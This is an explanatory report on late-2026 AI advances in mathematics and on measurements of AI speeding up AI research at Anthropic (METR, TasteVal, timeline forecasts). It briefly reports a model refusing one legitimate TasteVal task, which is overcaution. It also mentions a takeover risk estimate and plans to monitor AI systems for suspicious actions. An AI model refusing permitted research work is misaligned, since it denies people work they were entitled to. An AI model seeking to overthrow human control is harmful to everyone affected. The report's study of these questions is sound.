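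The simplex method, which dates from the 1940s, moves along the edges from corner to corner, improving the total. Its speed depends on how far apart two corners can be. In 1957 Warren Hirsch suggested that n − d edges are always enough to get between any two corners of a polyhedron with n sides in d dimensions. A cube has six sides and three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three edges apart. Francisco Santos disproved the conjecture in 2010 with a polyhedron that requires about 5% more edges than Hirsch allowed. That excess hardly matters for the speed of an algorithm, so researchers turned to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which allows any number of edges up to some fixed polynomial in n and d.

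*OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model constructed polyhedra in which the number of edges between some corners grows faster than any polynomial, and that Lean checked the proof. Gil Kalai and Daniel Kleitman proved in 1992 that about n^(log d) edges are always enough to connect two corners of a polyhedron with n facets in d dimensions, so the distances are superpolynomial but not exponential. No rule for choosing the next edge can therefore make the simplex method fast from every starting corner of these polyhedra.

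The other result is a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Computer scientists have had polynomial-time algorithms since 1979, but the number of arithmetic operations these need grows with the number of digits in the data. If the factory measures its materials to ten decimal places instead of two, the algorithm may need more steps. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of steps depends only on how many quantities and limits there are. Many researchers had hoped to get one by finding a better rule for the simplex method. The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture rules out the most direct version of that plan, but the model found an algorithm anyway.

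Huiberts writes that her colleagues disagreed about whether the polynomial Hirsch conjecture was true. Specialists therefore learned something new from the disproof, whereas the proof of VP ≠ VNP mostly confirmed what they believed. She says the results mark "the end of an era", even though she had felt that the AI companies were bound to reach her field eventually.

In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) describes major AI results in all areas of mathematics, many of them about questions he had posed or studied. Between 2009 and 2021, he and others ran 16 "polymath" projects, in which mathematicians worked on a problem together in public on blogs. One of these projects worked on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture without settling it. As with VP ≠ VNP, OpenAI did not disclose how much computing the disproof took, what the prompt was or how far people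 steered the model.

### Results from university researchers

On 23 November, the day of the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper about minimum spanning trees. For a set of towns and the possible roads between them, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of roads that connects all the towns. The paper presented the first algorithm that, without using random numbers, always finds one in a number of steps proportional to the size of the network. Earlier algorithms that fast used random numbers, and the best method without them was slower by a factor called the inverse Ackermann function, which is at most about 4 for any network that could exist in practice. The new algorithm therefore saves almost no time, but theorists had wanted it for decades, and Aaronson says that Dana Moshkovitz spent about two years on the problem.

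The paper credits its main ideas to the OpenAI model GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Its three authors, all academics, checked the argument carefully, then simplified and clarified it. Their work is more informative about what AI can do for ordinary researchers than the companies' own releases are, because they solved a problem of comparable age with a released model and stated which part of the work was theirs. Outsiders had no access to the internal models behind the companies' releases and do not know how much computing the companies used.

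In the same period, Yupan Liu used AI to help prove that QIP(2) = PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Theorists already knew that a quantum computer can verify the answers to all of these problems by exchanging three messages with an all-powerful but untrustworthy adviser. Liu showed that two messages are enough. Aaronson said that in 2025 this would have been one of the year's top results in complexity theory and the use of AI would have seemed strange, but in November 2026 he had to remind himself that it had happened.

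### An algorithm against encryption

On 30 November, *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson 2026) described a forthcoming Anthropic paper. The company's AI had found a quantum algorithm for a group of problems that new encryption standards rely on. Future quantum computers could break most of today's encryption, so standards bodies had advised a switch to "post-quantum" systems. Some of these are secure only if it is hard to recover secret numbers from many equations whose right-hand sides contain small random errors. The designers chose equations with a regular pattern to shorten the keys. The new algorithm solves the patterned versions in quasi-polynomial time, meaning n raised to a power of log n, which is far less than exponential time.

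Aaronson did not consider this an immediate danger. The attack requires a large quantum computer, its hidden constants are so big that it would be impractical even on one, and companies do not rely on these systems alone. The versions without a pattern still appear safe. In 2022, when the US standards institute NIST was choosing its standards, he had asked why it did not accept longer keys in exchange for a less structured problem, and he never got an answer that fully made sense to him. By 3 December, the US government and eight companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, were urging a rapid move to post-quantum encryption (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #197*).

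Fortnow would prefer P = NP, if it came with a fast algorithm for NP problems, because the algorithm would help to cure diseases and solve many other difficult problems. In a comment on his post, Gasarch replied that encryption would be broken first, and he doubts that civilisation would get through that period in good shape.

### Which parts of mathematical work AI has taken over

People still posed nearly all of the questions, several of them more than 40 years ago. AI chooses its own intermediate goals, as when OpenAI's model proved the Unique Games Conjecture as a step toward another result. That is a narrower skill than finding a new question that others will want to work on for decades. The releases give little evidence about whether AI can find such questions, because the companies mostly gave their models problems that were already famous.

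Choosing the right concepts can also be harder than proving the theorem. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes the theorem he considers his second best as "shockingly easy to prove". Once he had the preliminaries right, the proof took a few pages. Counting solved problems undervalues this kind of work, so it would be a poor way to measure whether AI can do it.

AI has taken over finding proofs more completely than any other part of research. But the last known solve rate, from OpenAI's October release, was only about 9%, and neither company has published one for the late November results. For a famous open problem, that is still far better than any person could expect to do. The spanning tree paper shows that the change now extends to people without access to the companies' internal models.

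Software does much of the checking as well. Aaronson now assumes that any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he hears otherwise. He has lost patience with critics who seize on small differences between a Lean proof and the accompanying paper. A friend of his remarked that cranks now publish false refutations of real solutions to the Millennium problems, where they used to publish false solutions. Aaronson's assumption is sensible for the headline results. But because of the mismatches in the October release, people who want to rely on a less famous result still have to compare the Lean statement with the paper. If there is no Lean proof, they may have to check everything, as Khanna and his co-authors did.

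Explanation is harder to classify. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic used Claude to shorten the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, about the length of Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP. This is progress on a task that seemed likely to take people years, but a reader cannot learn from code of that length why the theorem is true. Aaronson thinks it may take years to understand the new solutions. For spanning trees, people did the simplifying and clarifying, and it is unclear whether the model could have done this too or whether anyone asked it to.

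Explaining also brings less credit than proving. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, argues that mathematicians have always used proofs as a stand-in for their real goal, human understanding. This worked while nobody could produce a proof without understanding something. Machines now can, so he proposes that universities credit a new and compelling "motivated explanation" the way they used to credit proving an open problem.

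### Braverman's case for human judgement

Mark Braverman, a complexity theorist at Princeton, thinks people should never let AI take over the remaining task of judging which results matter. Aaronson published Braverman's essay on 4 December and said it was about "a final stronghold for human mathematicians".

Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that mathematicians should ask what they want to happen to mathematics. Asking only what will happen, he says, treats them as spectators. They rarely had to ask what they wanted in the past, because anyone who proved a difficult theorem had usually also done something significant, so difficulty served as a measure of value. It no longer does when proofs are easy to produce. He says mathematicians now have to argue openly about whether their subject is for understanding, competition, enjoyment, education or applications,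 and then decide how to combine these aims.

Braverman considers moving the goalposts part of the job, though critics may object that mathematicians prized proofs until machines could write them. All theorems are equally true, and most have no direct use, so their importance comes from the value people give them. If somebody discovered at noon how to make gold cheaply, he writes, nobody would accuse the appraisers of cheating for lowering its price by dinner. He thinks AI can help explore and evaluate questions but, however capable it becomes, cannot decide what matters to people, whom he regards as the point of reference and not "a runner being chased".

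He also argues on practical grounds that if machines do most intellectual work, a society can stay in control of them only if many people can question their output, and that mathematical training prepares people to do so. The cost is small, because academic research in mathematics employs only about 8,000 people in the United States. He wants people to go on doing research even where machines are faster, because a community can judge mathematics credibly only if many of its members still do it.

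### Objections to the argument

Some of the strongest objections appeared before Braverman's essay. In *Only Anatevka*, Ethan Sussman (2026), a postdoctoral researcher at Northwestern University, says he thinks mathematicians do not act on the values they profess. He discusses a petition complaining that AI may force people to abandon projects by proving the same results first, even if their own approach might have brought extra insight. "Forced by whom?" he asks. He argues that if the community valued understanding above new theorems, a second proof with more insight would still be worth finishing and would still help its author's career. In his view, mathematicians are blaming AI companies for incentives that mathematicians created.

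Bessis gives an example from his own career. After leaving academia and founding a start-up, he announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark at the bottom of the last slide of a conference talk, and he never wrote down the proof. He hoped that a younger mathematician would develop it, but he had already taken the credit by claiming the result, so no one else had a reason to write it up. Braverman concedes part of this, saying that mathematicians long avoided discussing taste and prestige openly. But his proposal relies on the same community, which has long known about the problem, to change what it rewards.

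In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford says that mathematicians, himself included, fear for their jobs, and he thinks many recent statements confuse this fear with the aims of research. He wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but not to keep problems unsolved merely to protect a familiar way of working. Braverman does not ask anyone to leave problems unsolved, but Juhász's warning still applies to any profession that proposes to decide for itself what its work is worth. The story about gold has the same weakness, because the appraisers keep their jobs after the price collapses but the miners may not, and research mathematicians have spent much of their working lives as miners.

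Braverman's central claim is also narrower than it first appears. Almost by definition, a machine cannot decide what matters to people, but it might learn to predict which questions mathematicians will find rewarding, and do so better than most mathematicians. If mathematicians usually followed its advice, they would keep the final say, but AI would do most of the choosing.

It is also unclear which people will decide. In September OpenAI's staff moved thousands of agents to Navier–Stokes because it looked promising, and the company chose the 4,000 problems for its October release. Mathematicians can decide which results to teach, publish and reward, but the companies decide which problems receive the most computing power, and they have commercial reasons to prefer famous ones. Theoretical computer scientists have at least begun to discuss the part they control. When Aaronson published the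 essay, he also advertised a survey in which Rocco Servedio, Ran Canetti and Yuval Rabani ask the field how FOCS, one of its two leading conferences, should change now that AI can prove theorems better than people.

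## Evidence on AI doing scientific and AI research in late 2026

AI companies also use their models to develop better models. This work is harder to check than a proof, because no program like Lean can confirm that an experiment was the right one to run. In October and November 2026, researchers published two attempts to measure how good AI has become at it. One was based on the pace of progress inside Anthropic, and the other on a comparison of models with experts.

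### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what AI models can do. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to 2.5 full-time staff examined whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and how much of any speed-up came from AI. The team interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on training, computing power, staffing and the test scores of unreleased models. But it did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or to those models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, although the companies give it free use of their models.

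The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one number. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate. Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

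METR combined this with its other evidence and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In well-specified tasks, people set the goal and the test of success before the work starts. METR said it would not be surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Including Anthropic's newer, unreleased models raised the company's estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He thinks someone who saw only the public models could argue that scores had jumped once, when Anthropic's large Mythos models arrived, and otherwise rose at the old pace. A single jump would matter much less than a lasting change of pace, because it would not speed up next year's progress.

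METR's data rule out a jump alone, but not a jump followed by faster growth. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits well. This is one person's fit to a few points, and growth still speeds up considerably under it.

Another difficulty is that the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. Alternatively, other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the tests, which would make their scores a poor guide to real progress and the Anthropic-only figure the better estimate.

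### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI help accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. For example, if the pace had doubled from 1 to 2, it would have risen only to about 1.2 without AI help. But METR had no decisive evidence for this share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. Other factors probably contributed more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

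Staff gave higher estimates of their own speed-up in informal polls on the company's chat system, where some answers from October were as high as 12 times. METR gave these answers little weight because staff had not thought about them for long.

It had good reason to be careful. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR let experienced software developers use AI for some tasks and not for others. The developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster, according to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025). Much better models have appeared since, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about 2026, but people may still misjudge how much time AI saves them. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

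Repeating the trial would not easily settle the matter. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) discusses newer data in which AI did seem to speed developers up, but by then METR no longer considered the trial's method reliable. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of public models most relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

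The published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also omits "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything not already public, removed this evidence on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to say that it had relied on redacted evidence, and it listed in general terms what it could not discuss. It also warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can therefore examine the AECI estimate, but they have to trust METR on what caused the acceleration.

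METR may also have overstated the result if progress was slower on messy work, where the goal is unclear and nobody can grade the outcome automatically. According to Chan and Huamani, METR found that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. But Anthropic's researchers reported signs that this might change soon.

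### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. To reach it, the company must make as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the fastest pace it had sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI is responsible for a substantial part of the speedup, and further acceleration must seem likely. Alternatively, the company would reach the threshold if it had a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

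On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold for faster progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*), and explicitly not on what it had observed from its current models. The policy allows this because the threshold applies if the company either observes or expects a doubling.

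The day before, Anthropic had written in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

Expectations are a sensible basis for an early warning because test scores show faster progress only after the company has done the research and trained the model. A company that waits for the scores will act late. On 2 November, Anthropic disclosed that it had failed to recognise an earlier significant acceleration until after it happened.

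In its August risk report, Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at below a factor of 2. METR examined the private version of that report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the company had plausibly crossed its threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty of these estimates, so nobody could have dated the crossing with any confidence.

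Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not publish them. Anthropic made the statement in a filing for its planned sale of shares, where a company must warn investors about risks and can be sued for misleading them. That gave it a reason to be careful, but the prospect of faster progress may also attract investors.

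Under the policy, Anthropic plans to respond to the threshold with more security research, closer checks of the models' behaviour and records of all critical work on AI development. AI would search these records for suspicious actions by staff or AI systems. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them alone.

### TasteVal

METR measured the overall pace of one company's progress. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one skill that AI research depends on, designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. This skill is part of research taste, which also includes choosing which questions to ask.

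The eight tasks are new and of the kind that AI developers work on, such as selecting training data or making a model resist harmful requests. The goal in each is to get the best possible score using one H100, an Nvidia chip for training AI. The participant, either a model or a human expert, describes an experiment in words. A separate AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results, and the participant then decides what to try next. A run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total.

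Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read about the subject for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting the results, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison. Each of 20 models attempted the tasks six times.

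Each model's result is a "compute multiplier". If an expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier on that task is 2. The overall figure is the geometric mean across tasks, so using half the expert's chip time on one task cancels out using double on another. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, so it typically needed less than half the chip time of the best expert attempt.

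The confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight tasks and the multipliers for single tasks often differ enormously. Opus 5.5 refused to attempt one task, but this apparently made little difference, since its multiplier was 2.25 when every participant was compared on the other seven. The comparison with the experts is also partly indirect. For the newest models, Jaffe and Sherburn first measured the advantage over an older model, Opus 5.0, and then multiplied it by Opus 5.0's multiplier relative to the experts. They did this because a direct comparison gives a model no credit for going beyond the experts' best score.

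Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. Their performance measured by the score at the end of a run, regardless of how quickly they reached it, has doubled every 14.6 months both before and after that date.

The two trends are compatible because progress slows during a run. If an expert spends the last 20 hours on a small improvement, a model only slightly better may reach the same score in half the time. The three-month doubling is therefore a good measure of how much computing a company could save on such experiments, but it doesn't mean the models' discoveries are getting twice as good every three months.

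Opus 5.5 was also much cheaper. An average run cost $282, including the chip and all the AI agents, compared with $9,123 for an expert run.

### What TasteVal leaves untested

Everyone uses the same coding agent, so the test does not measure whether a model can write and debug the code for its own experiments. To check whether separating directing from coding distorts the result, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both. Its multiplier was 0.80, against 0.84 when it directed the separate coding agent, so the separation made no measurable difference for that model. They did not repeat the check with Opus 5.5. The tasks also use one chip, while companies train their leading models on many thousands, where a coding mistake can be far more expensive.

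The tasks give quick and reliable scores, which researchers often lack. To see how much the scores help the models, Jaffe and Sherburn removed them, and the data for calculating them, from four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant, and the comparison was unfair to the models because the experts had worked with scores. But the result supports METR's concern that progress on well-specified tasks may exaggerate progress on messy ones. Without scores, the models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to what it predicted the hidden test would contain. Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data, and its tests often gave misleading results.

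The models also had weaknesses that the multiplier doesn't reflect. The best experts first measured how much scores varied by chance when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also combined several training runs in one experiment, so it rarely abandoned a bad idea halfway through.

An AI grader sorted 540 of the models' submissions by originality and found no truly new ideas. Most of the more efficient runs combined published methods in new ways, and some substantially changed one of the methods, but none included a component that wasn't already in the literature. The grader also found no such component in about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs.

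But the same is true of the human experts. Of their submissions, 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined known methods and 8% changed a known method. New ideas may be unnecessary or too risky in a task that lasts a few days, so the test cannot show that people are more original than the models. Combining known ideas can also achieve a lot, as it did in the proofs of VP ≠ VNP.

TasteVal also starts from a problem that people have already chosen. A different test, TASTE, comes closer to measuring how well AI chooses problems. Anthropic had experienced AI safety researchers compare pairs of research proposals, and kept 92 comparisons on which they could agree. It estimates that other researchers would agree with these judgements 77% of the time. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, scored 60% at its highest effort setting, and guessing would score 50%. With only 92 comparisons, chance could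 produce a difference of about ten points. AI may therefore have passed experts at choosing experiments while it was still barely better than guessing at judging proposals, but the two tests used different models, and the experts' judgements of the proposals may be wrong.

### Compute as a limit on AI research

A doubling of overall progress implies that researchers are working much more than twice as fast, because their work is only one of the inputs. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains how to estimate the speed-up.

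Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, so better algorithms have to account for the whole acceleration. Suppose they used to contribute a share s of progress. For the total to double, algorithms must now improve k times as fast, where

s·k + (1 − s) = 2.

k is 3 if s was a half, and 2.5 if s was two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's figures.

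Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two are equally important, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of their product. If computing power for experiments grows only as before, labour has to increase by a factor of k², or 4 to 9. Researchers also use up the easiest ideas sooner when they work faster, so she suggests that factor may now be around 10.

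This is close to the figure of 12 times from Anthropic's staff polls, but it depends heavily on her assumption about labour and computing. If labour accounted for two thirds of the work of discovery instead of half, an increase of about 3 to 5 times would be enough. If it accounted for only a third, the range would be 8 to 27 times. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain. Because it is calculated from METR's result, its rough agreement with the polls does not independently confirm that result.

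Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since provided information about the share s. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, 4 December 2026), he wrote that better algorithms had accounted for most of the growth in models' abilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the best available at the time, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which is less than outsiders had usually estimated. If algorithms contributed 80% of progress, for example, k would be only 2.25, and labour would have to increase about fivefold under Cotra's other assumptions.

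Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with his account of algorithms, because researchers usually have to train models to find out whether a new algorithm works. A company can use little compute to train its final model but need an enormous amount for the experiments that led to it.

Whether compute will hold back further acceleration is disputed. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent it over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that the doubling of progress disproves the strongest claims about bottlenecks, since AI labour has already made a large difference without a matching increase in compute. Davidson still thinks compute could become a limit later. Some algorithms may also show their advantages only in very large training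 runs, so a company could not discover them through any number of small experiments.

Better research taste produces more progress from the same compute. On tasks like those in TasteVal, replacing the best expert with Opus 5.5 is equivalent to having a chip 2.3 times as fast. More thinking between experiments may also help. When Jaffe and Sherburn forced Opus 5.0 to keep thinking while its experiments ran, its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38 at 53% higher cost, though the confidence interval includes zero improvement.

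A model that could predict the result of an experiment would not need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked several models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description of each experiment and the earlier results in the same run. The best models had closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. At the current rate, they would not close 90% of it until around October 2030. If this trend continues, AI researchers will still need many experiments for several years, even if they get much better at choosing them.

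### Calculations in theoretical physics

In other sciences too, AI does best where the question is precise. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues gave 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. The model got the right final answer on 49 of them, at an average cost of less than $3 each.

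Several of its answers looked wrong at first, but the mistakes turned out to be in the human solutions. If the researchers rechecked only the answers that differed from theirs, the corrections could only raise the score. Even so, few physicists could expect to do as well.

The 98% success rate on the physics problems is far above the 9.3% that OpenAI's internal model achieved on mathematical problems in October. But people had already solved the physics problems, each of which was small enough to finish in a day, while nobody knew how to solve the mathematical ones. The physics result therefore shows that AI can do much of a theorist's daily calculation cheaply and reliably, but it reveals little about whether AI can choose calculations that would teach physicists something new.

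### An enzyme system with no known function

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. Bacteria use CRISPR to recognise and cut the DNA of viruses, and biologists have adapted it to edit genes. The search took roughly 20,000 agent-hours, equivalent to about ten years of full-time work for one person.

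As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does. Agents can recognise that a stretch of DNA resembles known enzymes, but it normally takes laboratory experiments to find out how the enzymes it encodes behave. The discovery could be as useful as CRISPR or have no practical value.

Credit is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that he did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic told the *New York Times* that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them.

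As in the Navier–Stokes dispute, outsiders need the companies' records to judge how much the AI discovered by itself. But a Lean proof is correct no matter who had the idea, whereas biologists still have to show that the enzymes do anything interesting.

### A drug trial that takes years

Clinical trials are the clearest example of a research step that faster reasoning does not shorten. On 9 September 2026 Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company found with AI. It describes the trial as the first of its kind for a drug from generative AI. In the company's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

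A Phase 3 trial tests whether a drug works and is safe in a large group of patients. Doctors have to recruit and treat the patients, then wait to see whether the drug slows the damage to their lungs. AI might help to find suitable patients or analyse the results, but doctors would still need a year to observe a year of lung scarring. AI could save more time by proposing better drugs, so that fewer trials fail.

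Suppose finding a drug takes two years and testing it takes seven. If AI found the drug in a day, the process would still take seven years. AI research has much shorter delays, at least for small experiments. A complete TasteVal run takes at most five days, and the next one can start immediately.

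## How far the proofs should move forecasts of automated research

In November 2026, before Anthropic and OpenAI released the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, several forecasters moved up their dates for automated AI research. They were mainly responding to METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. As of early December, none of them seems to have published a new date because of the proofs.

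### Forecasts before 23 November

The most detailed forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. Roughly, this means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

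The group's earlier forecasts had changed more gradually. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for a lesser milestone, AI so useful for coding that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had become only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, then put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%.

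METR's report did more than anything else to change their minds. If AI accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, as METR had guessed, it was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. The speedup from AI was also five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, although overall progress had still been behind that schedule in July.

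Lifland and colleagues then estimated in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
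| Extend the growth in the speed-up that each extra point on a capability index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson in which better AI speeds up AI research | Some time in 2027 |
| Use the group's own model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

For the last estimate, Lifland and colleagues ran the model with many different settings and kept the runs in which AI multiplied the pace by 1.7 in November 2026. When the runs also had to match a smaller multiplier of 1.2 in May, the predicted date was later. The model had given the actual speed-up a very low probability, so the remaining runs have unusual settings. If the model leaves out some other cause of the speed-up, those runs will give the wrong date. Lifland and colleagues say that they reached no firm conclusion about why the model had been wrong, and that they published quickly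 because the matter was urgent.

The agreement among the six methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on reports by METR and Anthropic about a single company. None of them uses solved mathematical problems directly.

Other forecasters expected faster progress too. Croxton (*‘I was seriously wrong’*, 2026) reported on 19 November that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that if nobody slowed down, there was a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

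In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thought many people were only now making changes they should have made months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their work was going, so he didn't see why anyone needed METR to confirm it.

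On 22 November, the day before the proofs, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that people were changing their forecasts too quickly. He had earlier written a largely supportive explanation of METR's report. One of his objections is that METR studied only AI research. An AI that could replace AI researchers might still need data from other fields to outperform the experts there, and collecting that data could take a long time. Someone who already expected progress to stall at that stage has no reason to change their mind because of METR's report.

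### Responses to the proofs

The strongest reactions to the proofs did not include a date for automated research. On 25 November Aaronson wrote that the past week was much as he had always imagined the beginning of an AI singularity, a period in which AI progress becomes too fast for people to follow. He hoped it would "merely" be a singularity for hard mathematical problems, which left open whether the same would happen in other fields. Two days later, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) concluded that a threshold had "clearly been crossed", but that people still set the agenda, supplied the initial strategies and had to make sense of the results.

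Prediction markets on automated AI research also show no sign of having moved because of the proofs. But this is weak evidence that forecasters thought the proofs unimportant. Less than two weeks had passed, and the AI Futures Project plans to revise its forecasts only about once a quarter. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis had also appeared three days earlier, so it would be hard to tell which had caused a change.

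Aaronson responded to the proofs by slightly raising the probability he gives to P ≠ NP, but the change is not evidence about when AI will automate research.

### The argument from the proofs

Someone who thinks the proofs show that the automation of AI research is near has to defend four claims:

1. AI found original ideas on a problem that had defeated experts.
2. The same ability works in AI research.
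3. AI research depends on ideas more than on experiments or computing power.
4. AI will therefore automate AI research soon.

There is good evidence that AI found original ideas. In Anthropic's account of VP ≠ VNP, people helped only with the presentation. VentureBeat's remark that people supplied the initial strategies applies instead to Navier–Stokes, where OpenAI's model extended a method by two mathematicians in Madrid.

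The main ingredients of the proof had existed since the early 1990s, but specialists did not combine them successfully in the following three decades. The model may simply have tried more combinations than people had time for. Even so, combining known methods is also most of what human experts did in TasteVal. If AI can do this well in AI research too, it may not need deeper originality to take over much of the work. The proof does not show that AI can find a good question, because Valiant had already posed this one in 1979.

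### Whether the ability carries over

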